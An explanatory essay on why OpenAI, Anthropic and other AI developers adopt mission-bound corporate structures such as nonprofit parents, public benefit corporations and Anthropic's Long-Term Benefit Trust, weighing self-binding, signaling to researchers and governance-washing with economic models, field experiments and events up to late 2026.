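# Why AI developers adopt mission-bound corporate structures

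## What mission-bound structures are and who adopted them

A mission-bound structure is a legal form or governance device that ties a company to a stated public purpose besides profit. Two leading AI developers have one today. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs its business through a company that a charity controls. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a public purpose in its charter and lets a trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company, choose most of its directors. Elon Musk's xAI adopted a simpler mission-bound structure in 2023 and dropped it a year later.

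Building AI doesn't require a mission-bound corporate structure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, lists Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as ordinary for-profit companies in its comparison of developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could have organized themselves like most Silicon Valley startups, and people who have studied the two companies disagree about why their founders didn't.

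### Who governs an ordinary company

A corporation has a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and oversees the management. The shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit, and shareholders can sue a director who breaches it. Many directors receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, begins its case for a different arrangement with the fact that only shareholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Customers, and members of the public whom the company's product harms, do not have these rights. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favor such people at the shareholders' expense, but the incentives all push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests.

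A startup's shareholders are mostly founders, employees and investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article by Weiss, describes a fairly standard way for the founders and investors to share control. The founders control the board at first. Each venture capital firm that leads a large round of investment then usually takes a seat, until the two sides hold equal numbers and perhaps agree on a tie-breaking director. Investors may hold a majority late in the company's life, and they often have vetoes over strategic decisions well before that. Founders and early employees typically accept low salaries in return for shares whose value has no ceiling, while venture funds count on a few enormous successes to make up for the many startups that fail. Weiss observes that OpenAI and Anthropic broke with this pattern by giving much of the control to outsiders who are supposed to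 have no financial interest in the result.

### The nonprofit parent, the public benefit corporation and the trust

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company which can take investment and earn profit. The charity may not pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the nondistribution constraint, and state attorneys general can go to court if its directors stray from its charitable purpose. A charity has no shareholders and cannot sell shares, which makes it hard to raise billions of dollars. A company underneath it can sell shares, while the charity's board keeps the power to decide who runs that company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Yet the Foundation owned only 26 percent of the company when the present arrangement began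 in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board.

For several years OpenAI combined its nonprofit parent with a limit on what investors could earn, an arrangement it called "capped profit." First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. Weiss calls such limits practically unheard of among startups, since the chance of unlimited gain normally attracts both venture funds and staff.

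A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has offered the form since August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an online legal casebook. Unlike a charity, a PBC pays ordinary taxes, sells ordinary shares and may pay dividends. Its shareholders elect the whole board unless its charter provides otherwise. Anthropic considered the form useful but insufficient, because it legally allows directors to consider the public but gives the public no power over them.

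Founders also have great freedom in choosing the public benefit. Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. xAI registered under a similar law in Nevada, which uses the term "benefit corporation." Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole," with no mention of AI. A Nevada benefit corporation must also publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

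A trust that elects directors changes who votes for the board but still lets investors buy shares in the company. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the founder's children. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust," in which trustees serve a goal instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust whose goal mirrors the company's own. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares, called Class T, which lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. These shares have almost no financial value, so other investors own nearly all of the company's value but elect a minority of its board.

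### The dates

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and its early supporters pledged to donate $1 billion. In March 2019 OpenAI announced the capped-profit arm, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. Microsoft became its main partner soon afterwards and had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024.

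In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a PBC and release it from the nonprofit's control, giving the nonprofit shares in exchange. An April 2025 open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the rest of the plan went ahead. On October 28, 2025 the chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization was complete. The commercial arm had become a PBC under the renamed OpenAI Foundation, whose stake was then worth about $130 billion. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock that gains in proportion to the company's value, and Weiss thinks this wording may mean the end of the profit caps. On June 8, 2026 OpenAI said it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing.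 *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion.

Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2021. That year's investment documents provided for a forerunner of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee," which would not elect a director until 2023. Anthropic created the trust's special shares when it closed a $450 million investment round in May 2023, and described the arrangement publicly that September. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, one of which was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

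On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The company kept both its PBC form and the trust. The filing also set out a new special share, effective just before the sale, that would give the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on everything shareholders generally decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Trading began on November 19. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described the offering as the largest on record, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion.

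xAI's history is short. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit, amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation, and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, may be another case. It advertises a business model that insulates its safety work "from short-term commercial pressures." Weiss takes this as a possible hint of a similar structure, but the slogan does not describe one.

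### Why the explanations can overlap

Six explanations compete.

- Founders who expect money or rivalry to tempt them later may limit their own future choices while they still want to, which is self-binding.
- Researchers who care about safety cannot see an employer's intentions, so founders may accept a restriction as a costly signal, one that a less sincere employer would find too expensive to copy.
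- Donors cannot easily check what a laboratory does with their gifts, and may give more readily if the people in charge cannot keep the surplus.
- Founders may hope that legislators and regulators will trust a company more if it has a public purpose in its charter.
- Directors may want legal room to delay or withhold a profitable product without losing a lawsuit to their shareholders.
- The structure may be governance-washing, a safeguard for show that has little effect on decisions, a suspicion that AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised because shareholders can apparently overrule the trustees.

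Most of these explanations can be true together. A founder may sincerely fear temptation and also notice that a binding structure helps with hiring. OpenAI says its recapitalization would help it raise capital and attract and keep talent, while preserving governance focused on the mission. Governance-washing is the hardest to combine with the rest, since a restriction with no effect cannot bind anyone. Even so, a founder could believe in a structure that the company's publicists oversell.

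The people involved may also want different things. Founders propose a structure, lawyers draft it, investors agree to it and employees decide whether to work under it. In Anthropic's 2023 investment round, for example, the charter amendment that created the trust's shares came with a new board seat for investors in that round and later ones. The terms also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe for the shareholders' interests. An investor with no opinion about AI risk could have signed because of the seat and the failsafe, while a founder signed because of the trust.

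Morley and colleagues trace the trust to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good. Because Morley and colleagues worked for the company, their account is excellent evidence of how the trust operates but weaker evidence of why the founders wanted it. An investor's reasons for tolerating the trust would not settle why the founders wanted it either.

A developer's motive for keeping a structure can differ from its motive for adopting it, most clearly at OpenAI. By the company's own later account, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, its founders thought in 2015 that a charity would be the most effective vehicle for developing safe AI while "unencumbered by profit incentives." By December 2024, OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the charity's control, saying they needed to do so to secure more investment. They dropped that part of the plan after outside pressure, and completed the recapitalization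 only after nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general. The nonprofit parent therefore survived for reasons the founders may never have considered. Neither its survival nor the attempt to end its control is good evidence of how committed the founders were in 2015, since their circumstances had changed enormously in nine years.

A developer that keeps a mission-bound structure it could drop quietly probably gets something it values from it, but one that would face a public fight may keep the structure only to avoid that fight. xAI dropped its structure by amending its charter, and the public did not hear about it for more than a year. OpenAI had to deal with state officials, former employees who campaigned against its restructuring plan, and a lawsuit from Musk, which a judge dismissed only in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late.

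A company can also keep a mission-bound structure while changing the voting power around it. Anthropic went public with its trust intact, but the founders' new share gives them a majority of the general vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Evidence of why Anthropic created the trust in 2023 does not establish why it kept the trust on these terms in 2026.

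## Self-binding against future temptation

When the founders of AI companies had little money and no product, they believed advanced AI could be extremely profitable and extremely dangerous. They could foresee that large investors, a growing payroll and a rival a few months ahead would one day make a risky release look more reasonable than it did at the start. So they bound themselves early, giving up some of their freedom while they had little to lose by it and still wanted to.

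Much of the self-binding explanation is uncontroversial. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, accept that OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual structures largely because of safety. They attribute to both companies the theory that developers who look only at profit will make unsafe choices whenever those choices are more profitable. The self-binding explanation adds the less flattering claim that the founders expected to become such developers themselves.

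### Why good plans fail later

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes a plan will still want to follow it later. Often he won't. Suppose a person values a pleasure fully today, at half if it is a day away, and at 40 percent if it is two days away. On Monday a friend offers him 10 units of pleasure on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. These are worth 5 and 6 to him that day, so he decides to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so he takes the 10, even though the offer is the same and he has learned nothing new. If each extra day of delay had halved the value, he would have preferred the 10 on both days. Strotz showed that, in general, a person keeps to his plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate like this.

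Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best today but will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz described two sensible responses. A person can precommit, arranging matters so that tomorrow he does what seems best today. If he can't, he can rule out the plans he knows he would abandon and choose the best of the rest. For someone worried about AI, the second response could mean never starting a company. OpenAI rejected that option in its Charter, a public statement of its principles, because it thought that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to work at the cutting edge. Founders who took that view and distrusted their future selves needed a way to precommit.

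Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that the same problem arises even when nobody's values change. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood protection there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once houses are on the plain, even a well-meaning government will want to protect them. People know this, so they build anyway. The government would do better under a rule it could not break, such as "no flood relief, period" (St. Louis Fed, *Rules vs. Discretion*).

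The economist Thomas Schelling collected devices that people use to hold themselves to a plan. At a Denver clinic for cocaine users, a doctor in treatment could write a letter to the state medical board confessing his cocaine use and asking it to revoke his license. The clinic kept the letter, tested him at random, and mailed it if he failed. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard illustration of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew, who have wax in their ears, tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Both devices depend on other people, since a doctor who kept his own letter could burn it.

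### A worked example

Suppose the founders of an AI company consider a future product that would earn 10 and cause harm they count as a loss of 12. At founding they would refuse to release it, because they would count it as a net loss of 2. Years later they have investors to satisfy and a competitor with a similar product, and they give the harm only 0.7 of its former weight. The harm now counts as 8.4, so they see a net gain of 1.6 and release the product. Any weight below about 0.83 would have reversed the decision.

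Now suppose the founders had adopted a rule against such releases, and overriding it would cost them something, such as a lawsuit or the resignation of half their researchers. Any cost above 1.6 stops the release. In general, the safeguard works if

penalty > gain − (weight × harm).

The gain and the harm both grow with the stakes, so the penalty needed to deter the founders grows too. If the gain is 100 and the harm is 120, the founders count the harm as 84, and the penalty has to exceed 16. A penalty of 2, which worked when the stakes were lower, is no longer enough. A fixed safeguard can therefore work for years on small decisions and fail on the large one the founders adopted it for.

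Besides penalties, founders can cap what they and their investors stand to gain, or give the decision to someone who has no stake in the company but gives full weight to the harm. The table shows how attractive the release looks to whoever decides.

| Safeguard | Gain 10, harm 12 | Gain 100, harm 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6, release | +16, release |
| A penalty of 2 | −0.4, no release | +14, release |
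| A cap of 10 on the founders' gain | +1.6, release | −74, no release |
| An outsider decides | −2, no release | −20, no release |

A cap on investors' returns has no effect on ordinary temptations but greatly reduces enormous ones. OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment fits that pattern, and its decision to put a charity in control resembles the last row of the table. On paper, the company had the two devices that remain most effective as the stakes rise.

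OpenAI's profit cap still left a reason to seek more profit, because money above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, whose directors could also find good uses for it. Weiss adds that large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology and talent, so limiting their financial return does little to weaken their motive. He also doubts that outside directors would hold firm, since even those who want exactly what the public wants may give in to investors if the company would otherwise fail.

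The weight of 0.7 may reflect greed or fatigue, but it may also reflect something the founders have learned. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect. If the harm really is 8.4, a penalty of 2 blocks a release that should go ahead. Giving the harm less weight is also partly correct when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous product, because holding back may then prevent very little harm. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly argue that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does little good if Microsoft or Google races ahead. Founders who bind themselves therefore have to accept that they will sometimes have good reasons to regret it.

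### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, the year before it created the capped-profit arm. Parts of the Charter suggest that OpenAI expected temptation. It anticipated needing "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise the benefit to everyone. It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also worried that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions."

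That worry led OpenAI to promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was itself aiming for AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI would have had little reason to make this promise if it had expected only others to race.

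The promise also has the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. If a careful rival were a year from AGI and OpenAI were close behind, the rival might want to spend six months on extra safety tests, but only if it could trust OpenAI to stop competing. If the rival believed the promise and slowed down, OpenAI would have a real chance of finishing first, and so a strong reason to break a promise that had been sensible to make. A rival that foresees this won't slow down, so the promise achieves nothing unless something outside OpenAI's control enforces it.

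The Charter contains very little of that kind. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how close it was to AGI, and set no penalty for continuing to compete. When Anthropic pulled ahead in the spring of 2026 with a preview of its Mythos model, only OpenAI could decide whether that affected its promise. Humanity also cannot sue over a breach of fiduciary duty. The later capped-profit arrangement added some legal weight through what Weiss describes as a framework requiring managers to put safety before profit. But a manager under such a duty could still conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the safest outcome was for OpenAI to win.

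*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, presents both the promise and the profit cap as attempts to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant to ensure that "we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound," since that incentive might lead the company to release a catastrophically dangerous system. This comes close to self-binding, because OpenAI was describing a danger in its own incentives. Still, the paper is a company's public account of itself, written almost four years after it introduced the cap, and companies tend to recall their early motives favorably.

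The Charter is decent evidence that people at OpenAI foresaw the temptation, but only weak evidence that they did much to resist it. This would fit founders who were what economists call partially naive, meaning they knew they would be tempted but underestimated how strongly. Such a founder would expect a reminder and some embarrassment at breaking his word to be enough, so he would build a weak safeguard. A cynic would also build a weak safeguard, so its weakness alone doesn't show which kind of founder built it.

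### DeepMind's private bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to get a mission-bound structure. They never got the kind they wanted, but because they tried in private, their effort is harder to dismiss as publicity than a published promise would be.

Parmy Olson reported the end of that effort in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. According to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarizes her report, DeepMind had told its staff late the previous month that the talks were over. The founders had suggested, among other things, giving the laboratory the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had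 invested. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. A DeepMind spokesperson said afterwards that the company had explored different structures within Google's parent, Alphabet, and was proud to have operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

Google had also promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind. The promise attracted a lot of attention, although the board's members and powers were never clear to outsiders. Olson reported that a different body, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Publicity is a good explanation for a board that was so widely known and so poorly defined, but not for the talks. The founders could earn no public credit for a request the public didn't know about, and they risked annoying the company that funded them.

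DeepMind's staff knew about the talks and were told when they ended, so the founders may have had this smaller audience in mind. Being seen to fight for independence might have helped them keep researchers who would otherwise have left. The reported reasoning also concerns control by Google, not the founders' own future weakness. They had already sold the company, so a nonprofit structure would have taken far more from Google than from them. DeepMind is therefore good evidence that some founders of AI laboratories wanted legal protection for what their laboratory would do, but much weaker evidence that they wanted protection from their own future weakness.

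DeepMind's case also shows why founders who want such protection should arrange it early. By the time DeepMind's founders were negotiating, Google owned the laboratory and was covering its losses, so they had little to offer in exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic both began setting up their structures before they depended on a single large investor.

Later events suggest that DeepMind's founders had reason to worry. By spring 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was urging hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead. In a reorganization that August, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led DeepMind, became its chair with fewer management duties, and some teams moved into Google proper. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) described the reorganization as a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity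 crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

### Whom the structures bind

Thomas Hobbes stated the classic objection to self-binding in *Leviathan* (1651). Whoever can bind can also release, so a person who makes a promise only to himself can release himself whenever he likes. OpenAI has often changed the wording of its commitments. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped "safely" from the statement when it restructured. The principles Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat the promise to stop competing. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say who would decide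 when one had begun. One of his five principles is adaptability, the readiness to change position as the company learns more. He promises to be open about any changes, and having to explain them in public is a small penalty for making them.

Giving someone else control over the commitment does not fully answer Hobbes's objection either. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, which it had the right to do. Microsoft promptly offered jobs to him and Greg Brockman, and many of OpenAI's best researchers would probably have followed them. Altman was back within a week. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, the episode showed both the promise and the limits of the structure, because the directors could act against the company's financial interests but couldn't make their decision last.

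Even so, Hobbes's objection proves less than he thought, because a restriction can affect a decision without being unbreakable. In the worked example, the penalty for breaking it only has to exceed 1.6. OpenAI tried for a long time to end its nonprofit's control and failed, so a founder who wanted to make a later change of heart slow and embarrassing partly succeeded.

Elster raised a more damaging problem when he revised his own earlier view. In 1979 he had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, because the people who write a constitution are usually trying to bind others, such as a rival faction or a later generation.

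Something similar may be true of AI companies. If the founders in the earlier example always gave the harm its full weight, but their investors or successors gave it a weight of 0.7, the founders would still want the same rule, penalty and outside directors. Nobody can therefore tell from the documents alone whose weakness the founders had in mind. Anthropic's stated reasons for its trust mostly concern the pressure that shareholders put on directors, and OpenAI's founders worried in private emails about one another's power. Both fit Elster's later view better than his earlier one.

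A structure that keeps investors from taking control can also keep the founders in control. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that the members of OpenAI's nonprofit board choose their own successors and answer to no shareholders, so they are hard to remove if they pursue the mission badly. Founders who sit on such a board, or have friends on it, may like the arrangement for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

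The best test of self-binding is whether the founders let other people overrule them. By that standard, OpenAI's early structure has some claim to be self-binding, since its board could dismiss the chief executive and once did. Anthropic's founders took a similar risk when they agreed that the trust would eventually elect most of the board. Their new majority of the general shareholder vote, adopted for the 2026 stock market listing, is evidence against self-binding because it protects them from outside shareholders and places no check on their own power.

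## Signaling to safety-minded researchers

A founder who gives up some control over a company may get better staff in return. In 2015 Google and Facebook could outbid any new laboratory for the few people able to do leading AI research. Some of those researchers worried about where AI was heading and might have taken less money to work for someone who shared the worry. But any founder could claim to share it, and a researcher might find out whether the claim was true only years after turning down other offers.

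A mission-bound structure is harder to fake than a speech, so founders with a strong purpose and little money had a reason to advertise one. Even founders who were certain they would never give in to temptation, and so had no need to bind themselves, might adopt the structure to convince strangers of their purpose.

### When a restriction is convincing

The economist Michael Spence explained how such persuasion can work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able, but able applicants find education easier. If the extra pay a degree brings is worth the effort for able applicants but not for others, only the able will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful. At an AI company the roles are reversed, because the applicants are trying to judge a hidden quality of the employer.

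A sincere founder would turn down dangerous products anyway, so a structure that forbids them costs him mostly legal fees and a few lost investors. An insincere founder loses profits he was planning to make. Suppose the structure costs the sincere founder 2 and the insincere one 8, and being believed is worth 5 to either of them in better staff and lower salaries. The sincere founder gains 3 by adopting it, while the insincere one would lose 3. Only sincere founders adopt it, and researchers are right to trust those who do. Economists call this outcome separation, and it requires that

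cost to the sincere < value of being believed < cost to the insincere.

A structure isn't convincing just because it is expensive. Suppose adopting it costs a sincere founder 2 and an insincere founder 8, and being believed is worth more than 2 but less than 6 to either. An extra 4 in legal fees would raise the costs to 6 and 12, and neither would adopt it. Stronger competition for researchers can also make the signal unreliable. If it raised the value of being believed to 9, the insincere founder would gain by adopting the structure at a cost of 8.

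Now suppose the insincere founder can unwind the structure later, so that he loses 3 instead of 8 by adopting it. He can adopt it, hire the researchers, drop it and still come out 2 ahead. Once every founder adopts the structure, researchers learn nothing from it about who is sincere. If eight founders in ten are sincere, an applicant who reads a company's charter should still think there is an 80 percent chance that its founder is sincere. That much trust might be worth 4 to the insincere founder, which still leaves him 1 ahead. Sincere founders keep accepting the structure's constraints too, since a company without it would now look suspicious.

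The signal doesn't always fail this completely. If only half of all founders were sincere and everyone adopted the structure, researchers would give each founder even odds of being sincere. That belief would be worth 2.5 to an insincere founder, less than the 3 it costs to adopt and unwind the structure. Some insincere founders would not adopt it, so researchers could still learn a little from seeing it.

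Some AI developers' mission-bound structures have been much harder to undo than others. xAI dropped its benefit status so easily that researchers could have inferred almost nothing from that status, while OpenAI's leaders tried to free the company from its nonprofit and failed. Anthropic's trust, which a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change, is probably somewhere in between. Recruits, however, have to guess the difficulty in advance. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 could not have known how hard its leaders would later find it to separate the company from the nonprofit.

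A corporate structure can signal a commitment to safety only to researchers who know about it, and Anthropic was planning its trust about two years before it described the arrangement publicly. The founders could have told applicants about the trust in interviews, and the company's status as a public benefit corporation was public. Still, recruitment better explains why Anthropic publicized the trust than why its founders first planned one.

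### Why purpose can replace pay

The signal matters only if researchers care about an employer's purpose. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak analyzed workers with this kind of motivation in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, motivated workers get personal satisfaction from a project's success if they share the organization's mission. An employer whose mission they share can pay them less and still get more effort.

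In a simplified version, a researcher chooses the probability *e* that a project succeeds, and the effort reduces his payoff by *e*²/2. Success gives him a bonus *b* and satisfaction worth *θ*, so his best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*. If success is worth 0.8 to the company, it chooses the bonus that maximizes *e* × (0.8 − *b*), which is *b* = (0.8 − *θ*)/2.

| | Researcher indifferent to the mission (*θ* = 0) | Researcher who shares it (*θ* = 0.4) |
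|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% |
| Company's expected profit | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The company pays half the bonus and more than doubles its profit. But the researcher's satisfaction depends on what the company does with his work. If he suspects that the founders will abandon the mission once he has built the product, *θ* shrinks and the company has to pay him like anyone else. A structure that makes the mission hard to abandon can therefore save money on salaries, even for a founder who cares only about profit.

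### Field experiments on purpose and wages

Experiments with real jobs suggest that the effect can be large. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short-term jobs on two online marketplaces. She told a random subset about the employer's social responsibility, then observed what pay each person would accept. None of them knew they were in an experiment. On Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars, those told about the employer's social responsibility bid 44 percent less for the same job.

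On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most tasks take minutes and pay less than a dollar, the average worker barely responded to learning about the employer's social responsibility. But the best performers, who normally hold out for more money than other workers, gave up that premium. This is encouraging for an AI laboratory, which mostly wants the best performers.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) created a company that hired people to analyze Google Street View pictures. They varied the wage and whether the company advertised a social purpose, and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. According to WFAE (2019), a public radio station in North Carolina, the message about helping disadvantaged children raised the number of applicants by 25 percent. To attract as many with money alone, the company would have had to raise its pay from $11 an hour to almost $15. The people attracted by the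 social purpose also analyzed more pictures and made fewer mistakes.

Both experiments, however, tested messages that an employer could send without adopting a legal structure. The company in Burbano's Mechanical Turk experiment was fictitious, and its claims still impressed the best workers. If a paragraph about good works is enough to attract researchers, a founder has little reason to hand control to a charity. AI researchers probably demand more proof than online freelancers do, since they are choosing an employer for years and can ask former colleagues about it. It is less clear how much of that proof they look for in a corporate charter.

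A social purpose may also appeal to workers for self-interested reasons. Burbano surveyed her Mechanical Turk workers and found suggestive evidence that they took the message about social purpose as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. A mission-bound structure could attract researchers in the same way, even those with no fear of AI.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic recruited

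OpenAI promoted its nonprofit structure from the beginning. In its December 2015 launch announcement, it promised research "free from financial obligations" and encouraged its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, Sutskever told his co-founders in an email that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy, at least in the short run.

Some of the early recruits did give up money. Metz (2016) reported in *Inside OpenAI*, a Wired article, that Brockman asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, whom to hire, and Bengio listed the best researchers in the field. One recruit, Wojciech Zaremba, received competing offers of two or three times what he considered his market value. He called them "borderline crazy" and said they pushed him toward OpenAI. This roughly fits the signaling explanation, although people usually give flattering reasons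 for their career choices, and the recruits were also attracted by one another. OpenAI's pay could also be high. Its tax filings showed that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

By March 2019 OpenAI had decided that its mission alone was not enough to recruit people. When it announced its capped-profit arm that month, it said the new structure would let it attract employees with "startup-like equity," meaning shares that could make them rich. OpenAI was then a small laboratory that couldn't match Google's pay. By the time of its 2025 recapitalization, which it justified with a similar reason, it was a large one that had to match it. OpenAI has therefore cited recruitment both when it advertised a restriction on profit and when it loosened one.

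According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*, a key question in Musk's lawsuit was whether OpenAI used its nonprofit status to gain advantages in reputation, recruiting and taxes while its leaders were already planning to go commercial. In 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk wrote that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground." He plainly thought the reputation was valuable, but he didn't say whether he was worried about researchers, donors or the press. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had used its nonprofit status in this way.

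Anthropic's standard job advertisement has described the company as a public benefit corporation immediately before listing competitive pay, equity donation matching and a pleasant office. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company has also long pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading developers. Researchers who join for that reason may be responding to the legal form, but they may equally be influenced by the company's published research, its founders' decision to leave OpenAI, or friends who already work there.

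Data on retention do little to separate these causes. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that about 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If structure strongly affected retention, OpenAI's rate should have been closer to Anthropic's, and the rate at DeepMind, which never got the independence its founders wanted, should have been closer to Meta's. Four companies are too few to prove much, but their retention rates don't support a large effect.

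Money has since made the comparison harder. Staff who joined Anthropic early now own shares in a company worth about $1.5 trillion, so even a researcher with no interest in its mission had a strong reason to stay. Jobs with low pay mostly attract people who believe in the work, and a mission-bound company loses this way of screening recruits when it becomes enormously valuable. Loyalty to colleagues matters too. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened in November 2023 to follow Altman to Microsoft, an ordinary for-profit company.

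### The resignations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement, according to Fortune.

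Coxon's resignation was itself a costly signal. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Someone exaggerating the danger to raise Anthropic's value would have waited. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking OpenAI too, which if anything makes him more believable.

He did not accuse Anthropic of lying about its intentions. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher considered the safety work at both companies real but inadequate to that pressure. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend,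 publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and said he believed the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

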